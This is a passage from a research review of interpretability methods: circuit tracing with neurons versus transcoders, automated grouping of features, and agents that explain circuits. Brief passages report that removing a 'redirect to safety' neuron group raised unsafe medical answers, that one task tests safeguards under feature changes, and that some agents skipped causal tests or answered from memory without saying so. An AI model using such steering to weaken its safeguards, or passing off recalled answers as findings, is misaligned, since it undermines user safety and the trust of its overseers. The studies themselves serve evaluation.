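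Arora and colleagues also changed the attribution method, from integrated gradients to RelP. Integrated gradients, the multi-point method that Marks and colleagues used, takes many backward passes and can be noisy, while RelP needs only one pass. RelP freezes the same parts of the model as an attribution graph does, along with the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function. It scores a neuron as Marks and colleagues did, multiplying the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on two prompts. If there is no second prompt, it multiplies the gradient by the activation itself.

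Current MLP layers often multiply two numbers to get an activation. Scoring each number by multiplying it by its ordinary gradient would count the product twice. If the numbers are 2 and 3, each gets a score of 6, for a total of 12, although their product is only 6. RelP halves the gradients, so each number gets a score of 3.

Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence. For each type, they used 300 pairs of prompts to select neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing all other neurons' activations with averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Removing those 200 or so neurons eliminated nearly all of it. SAE circuits needed a similar number of features.

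A small set of neurons can still have complicated connections. In a separate test, recovering just over 80% of the preference took about 100,000 edges. Nobody could read such a circuit without further pruning or grouping.

Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Of the 257 neurons with high scores, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name other states' capitals. On a set of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. The groups look tidy partly because the researchers chose neurons whose descriptions fit, but the interventions are independent evidence for the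 neurons' roles.

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons, which seems to conflict with these results, but they used a different test. They set every neuron below a chosen activation threshold to zero and measured how well the rest reproduced the model. Arora and colleagues kept the original model intact while they scored the neurons, then measured how few were needed for one particular choice. A model may need many weakly active neurons to produce text in general but only a few hundred to choose between "is" and "are". Arora and colleagues also point out that Ameisen and colleagues never reported using the same gradient-based tracing on neurons without a threshold.

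### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features closely match single neurons, so the two kinds of unit partly overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the encoder and decoder vectors of features from 13 open transcoders with the corresponding weights of neurons. In late layers, features whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same neuron often accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

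The features that copied neurons also reproduced the original layer's Jacobian better than other features did, and were more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and about 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and roughly half of those were copies. A role assigned to a feature without a match may therefore belong to a unit that another training run would not produce.

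Transcoders do have advantages over neurons. The researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 examples. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as features, but they were harder to interpret at lower activations, where the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A researcher who needs units that represent specific concepts may therefore have to use transcoders, even though their features are less stable.

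### Models trained to have readable circuits

Another approach avoids the choice by training a model whose own units are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

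They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string.

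Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to mistake a nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict an error on new inputs.

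Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps, or bridges, between their activations. In one of only two such tests, they changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model and passed the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in these models have understandable functions, which was not true of an ordinary model.

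But readable units do not guarantee a faithful circuit. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the finding that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the circuit search on a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Yet the model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule.

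In another test, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The search for circuits used only examples with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the same shortcut.

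Drori blames the search method, which can combine deletions until the remaining units happen to give the right answer. Drori also set deleted units to zero instead of their averages, which may have made the problem worse. A commenter on the study suspected that neuron circuits have the same weakness. The risk is probably smaller for the circuits of Arora and colleagues, who ranked neurons by attribution instead of searching for a combination that worked, but nobody has ruled it out.

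### How much a role depends on the units

The "Texas" step does not seem to depend on one tool. Researchers found it with CLT features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B, and with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In each case, changing the group of features or neurons altered the answer in the expected way. Because the models differ, these results don't prove that any one graph is complete, but they make it unlikely that the step is an artefact of transcoder training.

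More detailed claims are more likely to change with the kind of unit used. On the same prompt and model, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders gave different results on whether "sell" came from memory alone or partly from general knowledge of verbs. They also differed on whether the model alternates between Copenhagen and Denmark. Claims about the number of steps or the exact role of one feature therefore need support from a second kind of unit or from an experiment that blocks the proposed step in the original model.

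## Evidence from automatic annotation: describing a feature by its role

After tracing and pruning an attribution graph, someone still has to read it. Sorting the features into supernodes and naming them is the slow part. According to Patel and colleagues, annotating one graph in full can take a researcher one to two hours, so nobody can study thousands of prompts this way.

Three methods from 2026 automate this work. All are designed to group features that play the same role on a prompt, but they use different evidence of that role: the features' labels, their responses to a set of test prompts, or the words that activate them and the outputs they make more likely.

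### Grouping features by their labels

Patel and colleagues made graphs for Gemma-2-2B with circuit-tracer and per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini labelled each feature from five activating passages and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. Its instructions distinguished a feature that represents a concept, such as "Texas", from one that promotes it, such as "say Texas". GPT-5 mini then grouped the features in three phases:

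1. It read the labels of the 50 most influential features, proposed named groups, and left out features that seemed irrelevant to the prompt.
2. It went through the remaining features 50 at a time. It added each one to an existing group, left it out or, rarely, started a new group.
3. It reviewed the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with 585 features costs about 60 cents, cheap enough that the researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text.

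The method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and token position. It could therefore group two "Texas" features together even if one contributed to the answer and the other had almost no effect on it.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) groups SAE features without labels. It represents each feature by the model's internal states on the tokens where the feature is most active, giving more weight to stronger activations. The distance between two features is the least total movement of weight needed to turn one set of states into the other. Features that are active in similar contexts are close together, even if they are never active on the same token. For the Dallas prompt, this produced groups similar to the published manual ones. But the distance depends only on where features are active, so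 it can't separate features that are active in the same contexts but have different effects.

### Grouping features by their responses to test prompts

A label based on a large body of text may not describe what a feature does on one prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) therefore test each feature in a graph on about five short prompts, or probes, that a language model writes to suit the original prompt. The probes for the Dallas prompt include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

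One feature was active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt. Across the probes, it was also active on "the" and "as", which suggests that it wasn't responding to "is" specifically. Its strongest activation came just before the word "capital", and Birardi and Paulo named it "Say (capital)". It was active on "is" before "Austin" too, so it may promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital".

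Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles.

| Role | Pattern across the probes |
|---|---|
| Single word | Most active on the same content word each time |
| Concept | Most active on several related content words |
| Relationship | Active across much of the prompt, without a clear peak |
| "Say X" | In layer 7 or later, and most active on function words such as "is" near a content word X |

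Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because the rules are fixed, a researcher can look up why a feature is in a group. Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs, but shifting each of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The number of roles is less certain, since standard clustering methods divided the same measurements into 8 to 13 types.

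These roles are still inferred from where a feature is active. The name "Say (Austin)" is a guess about the feature's output, because the rules use the word that tends to follow, not the tokens the feature promotes.

### Grouping features by their causes and effects

ADAG, the pipeline that Arora and colleagues built, measures both sides of a role. It can work with different kinds of unit, but they mainly used it on neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, it calculates how much every token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens:

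input from token *i* = *x*_i · ∂*a*/∂*x*_i

effect on output *j* = *a* × ∂*L*_j/∂*a*

Here *x*_i is the embedding of token *i*, *a* is the neuron's activation, and *L*_j is the logit of output *j*. The gradients come from RelP, the same modified backward pass used to select the neurons for the circuit.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the Dallas prompt. "Dallas" might account for 1.5 of this, "capital" for 0.3 and the other words for 0.2. The neuron might then raise the logit for "Austin" by 0.8 and lower the logit for "Oklahoma" by 0.2. These two lists, of input contributions and logit effects, make up the neuron's attribution profile.

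The text near a token often doesn't explain why a neuron activates there, which is one reason to trace the neuron's inputs through the whole prompt. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer and traced their strongest activations back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a label based on the words around the activating token may miss the earlier words that caused the activation. The researchers tested neurons in only one model, so we don't know whether the same is true of transcoder features.

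ADAG groups neurons by comparing their profiles on each prompt. For each pair, it calculates the cosine similarity of the two input lists and of the two output lists, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, as the DAFI agent does for its Input score. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if both their causes and their effects match, as these invented pairs show.

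| Pair of neurons | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause, same effect | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same cause, barely related effects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Same cause, opposite effects | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

ADAG averages this similarity over all the prompts on which both neurons are in the circuit. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups, though a person still has to choose how many. With 16 groups on questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of the neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output. When the researchers instead joined the two lists end to end and used standard *k*-means clustering, the figure was 14.4%.

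ADAG describes a group by applying the procedure of Bills and colleagues to the group's average profile instead of a neuron's activations. One language model, the explainer, writes the description, and another, the simulator, uses it to predict the numbers in the profile. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. ADAG does this separately for inputs and outputs, keeps the best of several descriptions for each, and condenses the two into a label of one to three words.

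### How the results compare with human annotation

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated. They had a language model describe each group, then gave a judge two tasks. In feature detection, the judge read the description and ten feature labels and had to pick the one that belonged to the group. In text detection, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated features in the group.

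| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The comparison is fairest with the top 50 features, because the automatic groups were then about the same size as the human ones. The automatic groups did much better on feature detection, but this test favours them because they consist of features with similar labels, and the judge uses those labels to decide which feature belongs. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their connections in the graph. The two kinds of group did equally well on text detection, which depends less on the labels.

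The wrong answers were drawn from ungrouped features, which probably also contributed to the 93.4% score. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so a wrong answer could be another "Texas" feature they had left out. The automatic method leaves out fewer such features when it works through the whole graph.

Arora and colleagues tested ADAG's descriptions on eight groups of neurons that they had chosen by hand for the Dallas question. A human expert and the explainer saw the same evidence, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions. The mean scores for inputs were almost the same, at 0.779 for the human and 0.774 for ADAG. For outputs, ADAG scored 0.812 and the human 0.648.

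ADAG's advantage on outputs is hard to interpret. Its score is the best of 20 attempts, and the simulator itself selected that attempt. The simulator also predicted effects on the same prompts that the explainer had read, so a description could do well by listing individual results. Some descriptions from ADAG's full run on capitals do this. One includes numbers that the simulator has to predict, "Honolulu -10" and "Boise 0", which a person summarising the group would be unlikely to list.

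Some of the input descriptions are also poor. For example, the input description for the group labelled "Florida geography" is about names that include "Tucson", "Cedar" or "Birmingham", although the output description correctly mentions Tallahassee and Jacksonville.

Birardi and Paulo evaluated their method on the Dallas graph using completeness and replacement scores. The method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight groups, including "Texas", "Say (capital)" and "Say (Austin)". Keeping only these features gave a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a published human version. But the human version has only 21 features, and both scores count any omitted feature as an error. The automatic version therefore scores higher mostly because it keeps more of the graph.

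### Whether the groups control the answer

Patel and colleagues tested their method on 100 prompts about capitals, half for US states and half for countries, and it found the intermediate step in 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the method missed them. In the third, the pruned graph contained none.

GPT-5 mini received each prompt and the model's predictions, and it could have inferred without any graph that Dallas is in Texas. It was instructed to take group names from the feature labels, which should limit this problem, but changing the features is a more convincing check. Suppressing the group for the state or country made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activation made that answer more likely, including on prompts the model had originally got wrong.

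They also ran the method on the model's own neurons, and it placed only 21.6% of them in groups, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", it produced a "Vermont" group from the transcoder features but not from the neurons. The percentages slightly exaggerate the difference because the neuron graphs, which had about 148 units each compared with about 45 in the transcoder graphs, probably included more units with little influence.

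Birardi and Paulo ran a much larger set of tests, with 44,596 interventions. In each one, they tried to swap one answer for another. To change Indiana's capital to Minnesota's, for example, they suppressed the Indiana features on a prompt about Fort Wayne and added the features their method had found for Minnesota. The model's next token changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St. Paul". They counted a swap as a success if the new answer, or a distinctive part of it, appeared in the model's continuation.

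The tests used four kinds of question: the capital of a city's state, the author of a character's book, the founder of the company behind a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. Each kind had groups for the starting item, the intermediate step and the answer. The "fixed" columns below show results using all three groups at one strength. The "best" column for labelled groups counts a swap as successful if any of the seven combinations of these groups worked, either at the usual strength or, if that failed, at a better one found by search.

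They compared the results with two controls. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups but were drawn from outside them. The "best" column for the random sets allows three sets per swap. The influence-matched sets contained the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled features.

| Question | Swaps | Labelled, fixed | Random, fixed | Labelled, best | Random, best | Influence-matched |
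|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 4.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 0% | 77.8% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 0.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 0% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did better in every comparison, though their lead over influence-matched sets for paintings could be due to chance. The two random-baseline figures for state capitals are inconsistent, because the best of three attempts can't succeed less often than a single attempt under the same scoring. Both are still far below the figures for labelled groups.

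The labelled groups also had more chances to succeed, with seven combinations against three random sets or one influence-matched set, but a further test suggests that this does not fully explain their success. Birardi and Paulo tried swaps from the other 49 states to Texas, which succeeded for 40 states with their own Texas groups and for 38 with the published human groups. When they shuffled the labels of the human groups, which changed the features used in each combination, none of the swaps worked, even with the same number of combinations. The shuffled versions used less influential features on average, so the comparison is not perfect.

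The human-made groups produced nearly the same result with about 4 added features per intervention, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. A researcher who wants a readable circuit might reasonably prefer the human-made ones.

In Birardi and Paulo's controls, random sets removed the original answer in 83% of the state swaps, compared with 93% for the labelled groups. In the other three domains, the random sets removed it more often than the labelled groups did. Simpler steering tests therefore give weak evidence for a label if they only show that the original answer was lost. They give better evidence if they produce a particular new answer, which is much less likely to happen by accident. For the same reason, the more informative result in Patel and colleagues' check is that doubling the group made the correct answer more likely.

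The groups for different steps also had different effects. Changing the state and capital groups worked in 43.6% of swaps at the fixed strength, but changing the city group as well reduced the success rate to about 31%. For books, adding the character group reduced the rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city features represent what the model has read, while the state and capital features represent what it should produce. If so, amplifying the city features would mostly add interference.

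Some failures showed that a label was wrong or too broad. Swapping the "company" features from Windows to the headset maker Oculus should have led the model to name Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, but it predicted "Rift", an Oculus product. These features seem to have represented the company's product more than the company. Similarly, a group of features labeled "Kansas" led the model to name the city of Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka.

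### Steering the groups that ADAG found

Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on the whole set of questions about state capitals, using 64 groups. On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and made "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" more likely. Removing "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". Both results fit the labels, and no human had chosen the groups. Removing most of the other groups had little effect, as expected for groups that mainly concern other states.

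Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a case with no known circuit. Llama sometimes gave unsafe medical advice in response to one prompt, and other researchers had written 150 variants of it that produced such advice at very different rates. ADAG traced the variants and divided the neurons into 20 groups. Removing a group of 13 neurons whose label mentioned redirecting the user to safety raised the share of unsafe answers to the original prompt from 28% to 88%, though it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Across the variants, the model also gave unsafe advice less often when this group contributed more. The group therefore seems to protect against unsafe answers, as its label suggests.

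Other labels were less reliable. Doubling the activation of a group labeled "safety refusal trigger" should have made unsafe answers less common, but it raised their share from 28% to 66%. Removing another group eliminated the unsafe answers, but the researchers think its neurons handle instruction-following in general. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about medical safety.

### What the scores measure

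Arithmetic shows most clearly that a group can be easy to describe without explaining the computation. The earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 groups, but a language model judged that only 12 of the group names described any arithmetic mechanism. About 65% referred to symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and another 29% referred only to producing a number.

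On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on feature detection. The judge could easily recognise a feature that belonged to the "plus sign" group, so the score was high even though the groups showed almost nothing about how the model adds. The researchers conclude that such scores measure a group's coherence rather than whether it reveals meaningful structure.

Arora and colleagues found more of that structure with ADAG. They traced all 10,000 two-digit addition problems in their set and obtained groups such as "sums near 42" and "correct even sums". The two studies used different models and units, so the method may not explain the whole difference. But ADAG can compare a neuron's effects across thousands of problems, while a label written from ordinary text may not mention sums.

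These groups were hard to confirm by steering. For 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the model's answer from 42. The probability of 42 was about the same after removing "sums near 42" as after removing an unrelated group. Removing one of the groups for even sums made the odd numbers 41 and 43 slightly more likely, which fits its label. If several groups do similar work in parallel, researchers would have to remove them in combination to find out what each contributes.

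Features with the same description can also have different effects. A May 2026 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses a prompt asking for the colour of grass in one word. Several CLT features were active both on the word "green" and in related contexts. The update reports that features like these, which activate on similar text and promote similar tokens, often affect the model's behaviour differently. A method that groups features by their labels would probably put them together and score well for doing so.

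The features' connections could help tell them apart, and the update tests this idea. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the test uses selected prompts, so we don't know how often connections reveal a difference that descriptions miss.

ADAG could separate the "green" features if they raised different outputs on the prompts it traced. However, its profiles contain only the words in the prompt and the possible answers. On the Dallas question, a "Dallas" neuron and a "Texas" neuron can both get most of their input from the word "Dallas" and both raise "Austin", so their profiles may be nearly identical. This may be why ADAG's full run produced a single group called "Dallas Texas", while the researchers' own annotation had separate groups for the city and the state. The combined group has a clear description and a strong effect on the answer, but it hides the step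 from Dallas to Texas. A method also has to use the edges between the neurons to recover that step.

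## Agents that trace circuits: what has been built and how a joined pipeline would work

Annotation methods start from a finished graph and name its parts. An agent can also choose which path to follow next and run experiments on what it finds. In 2026 several groups built agents for parts of this work, and others tested how far to trust them.

### An agent that answers questions about a graph

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that answers plain-language questions about a model, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents use tools to step through an attribution graph. On the Dallas prompt, for example, an agent might start at "Austin", look up its strongest inputs, find the "say Austin" features, and then move to "Texas" and "Dallas".

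The language models behind the agents need no extra training. Each kind of question has a "skill", a set of written instructions and tools, such as one for steering transcoder features. A researcher can extend the system by writing another skill.

The first of three test tasks is to detect spurious features in the circuit behind a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations:

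score = *θ* · *x*

Here *x* is the residual stream and *θ* is a direction that represents the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows how to build an attribution graph for such a score, using the same method as for a token but tracing back from the probe's score instead of a logit. If a probe for abusive comments got much of its score from a feature for the name of a religion, the graph would show it.

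The second task is to recover a secret word from models trained to hint at the word without saying it. The third concerns how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone changes its features.

On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or outperformed specialised methods that don't use the graph. This shows that agents can get useful answers when given a graph, but not how much the graph contributed. To find a secret word, for example, an agent may only need one active feature whose label names it, which it could find without following any edges. A direct test would give the agents the same nodes with the edges shuffled. If they did just as well, the edges would not be helping.

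### Searching many graphs for something interesting

Circuit Oracle starts from a question, whereas Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and looked for anything surprising. They left out passages where the next word was very easy to predict or was a common function word. GPT-5.4 rated each annotated graph on several criteria, and the researchers reviewed the ten it selected and found two of interest.

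In the first, the text says that a highway "begins to follow the North", and Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". Groups of features for rivers and streams were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is usually the name of a river, so the river features may just have helped the model choose "Fork". If suppressing those features stopped the model from writing "River" but not "Fork", that would favour planning.

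The second passage ends partway through a sentence about a film that won the Academy Award for "Best", and the model continued with "Animated". The graph had a separate group for each likely award category, so the model seems to have promoted several answers in parallel.

The annotation would have cost around $50, while a researcher would have needed at least 1,000 hours to do it by hand. But we can't tell how good the search was without a comparison set of ten random graphs. We also don't know how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting.

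This kind of search can also find only what the group names describe. The same method produced almost no groups that described how the model adds, so a graph that showed an unusual way of adding would probably have received a low rating.

### Neurons that people had already found

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a second part of InterpAgent, called FeatureFinder, that searches for features before anyone labels them. It tests whether each feature is more active on one group of prompts than on the rest. They applied it to the neurons of a weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues, using 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python syntax.

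FeatureFinder's best match for double-quoted strings was neuron 863, and neuron 2790 was one of its best matches for single-quoted strings. Gao and colleagues had already identified both by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the manual work took about a day, compared with less than two minutes for the agent.

But the manual analysis had identified four key neurons, and the agent missed two of them. Its search missed one because that neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of string. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The search missed it because the search measured activations inside the MLP layer, while this neuron's signal appears in what the layer adds to the residual stream.

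Searching for differences between groups tends to miss features that do the same job in both groups, even when a circuit depends on them. FeatureFinder also returns a list of neurons without the connections between them, so its output is evidence for some of the circuit's nodes but none of its edges.

### Agents tested on circuits with known roles

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers that perform tasks such as counting and sorting. Each transformer started as a short program that software had converted into a network. Other researchers had then retrained the networks to make their weights more natural while keeping each step of the program in the same place. The correct explanation of each of the 163 components (attention heads and MLP layers) is therefore known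 from the program.

One of these models reads a sequence and outputs, at each position, the fraction of items so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and a later attention head averages the marks.

The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it records activity, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, with up to three attempts in total. It then gives each component one of five tags and a written description of its role, and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

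| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Role descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look because one tag applies to 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. Writing descriptions is a harder test, and even the best agents averaged only slightly above 0.5, the score for a partly correct description.

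The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they had problems testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often covered only part of the proposed role. In one case, an agent proposed that a layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It tested this by removing a neuron at the spam words, which didn't check whether the layer used information from the earlier words.

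Testing still helped. Without it, the share of tasks Claude got right fell from 75% to 65% and Gemini's share fell from 83% to 69%, though GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%.

The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It named the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. A benchmark that scored only the final answer would not have shown how often Claude Code skipped the causal test.

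Khan and colleagues then tested the agent on ten components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent described eight correctly and two partly correctly. With GPT-5.4, it got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best descriptions for the small models but got seven of the ten wrong here, mostly because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. Ten components is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that success on artificial circuits only weakly predicts success on real ones.

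### When the agent may already know the answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with the ones researchers had published. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass.

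One of the circuits picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so a reader would have had trouble telling whether it had remembered the circuit or discovered it.

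To find out whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies:

shown result = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply once *α* passed 0.7, so memory can't fully explain Claude's accuracy. Below 0.7 it barely changed, either because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still make out the pattern through the noise.

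The published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

They therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They use the size of this change as the distance between two heads, and from these distances they calculate a score from −1 to 1 that is high when heads resemble others in their own group more than those outside it. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, groups made by experts scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The score covers only the grouping, so a group of similar heads could score well even if its description were completely wrong.

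### A design for a joined pipeline

Each of these agents does part of the work of explaining a feature's role, and the pipeline below joins the parts. The pipeline is a proposed design based on the studies of labelling, tracing and perturbation, and it has not been built.

| Step | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose paired prompts | Language models can write them | A check that a pair isolates one step |
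| 2. Compute the graph and its error share | The circuit-tracer library | An agreed limit on the error share |
| 3. Select influential nodes | Influence rankings and one-shot annotation | A reliable way to find inactive features that matter |
| 4. Test input and output descriptions | Agents such as DAFI and InterpAgent | Evidence that they work as well on transcoder features |
| 5. Write a role claim | ADAG's descriptions of causes and effects | Descriptions that include links between features |
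| 6. Predict a perturbation's result | Nothing specialised, though a dated record would do | Sound test plans from agents |
| 7. Run it with controls | Patching in circuit-tracer, and scripts for matched controls | Agents whose code runs reliably |
| 8. Repeat on new prompts | Scripts for batches of prompts | A way to match features that do the same job on different prompts |

The fourth step needs some care because both labelling agents were tested mainly on SAE features, while the graphs use transcoder features. The two kinds seem about equally easy to interpret, so the agents will probably work on transcoder features too, but someone should check.

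### Following "Texas" from prompt to graph

For the "Texas" feature, a suitable pair is the Dallas prompt and the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Gemma-2-2B should answer "Austin" to the first and "Sacramento" to the second. Only the city changes, so differences between the two graphs should mostly concern the city and its state. A third prompt could ask which state contains Dallas. "Texas" is then the answer instead of an intermediate step, which helps show how far a claim about the feature extends.

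The pipeline then computes a graph for each prompt and measures how much of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes. It should also measure the share of each important node's input that comes from errors. If that share were 15% for "Texas", the graph could still support a claim about what drives the feature. If it were 70%, the pipeline should drop that part of the claim and report only the feature's effects. Researchers would have to set the limit before looking at the graph, since it is easy to justify a generous one afterwards.

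Hanna and colleagues support both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for this model, so the pipeline can build both kinds of graph. If the step through "Texas" appears in only one graph, the claim needs a stronger test.

Suppose the pruned graph has 80 nodes. One-shot annotation would give each a provisional label and sort them into groups for a few cents. The pipeline would then pick perhaps eight features for closer study: the strongest "Texas" and "say Austin" features, those on the direct path from "Dallas" to the answer, and the "California" features from the Oakland graph, which the later swap requires. It should rank nodes by influence before using their labels. Otherwise it might discard an important feature because its label seems dull or irrelevant, as "synergy" would on a prompt about Michael Jordan.

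### Testing the label and writing the claim

A labelling agent now tests what activates each chosen feature and what it promotes. For the "Texas" feature, the agent would write sentences about Houston or the Alamo, which should activate the feature, and sentences about Oklahoma or New Mexico, which should not. It would then increase the feature's activation in text that already activates it and record which tokens become more likely.

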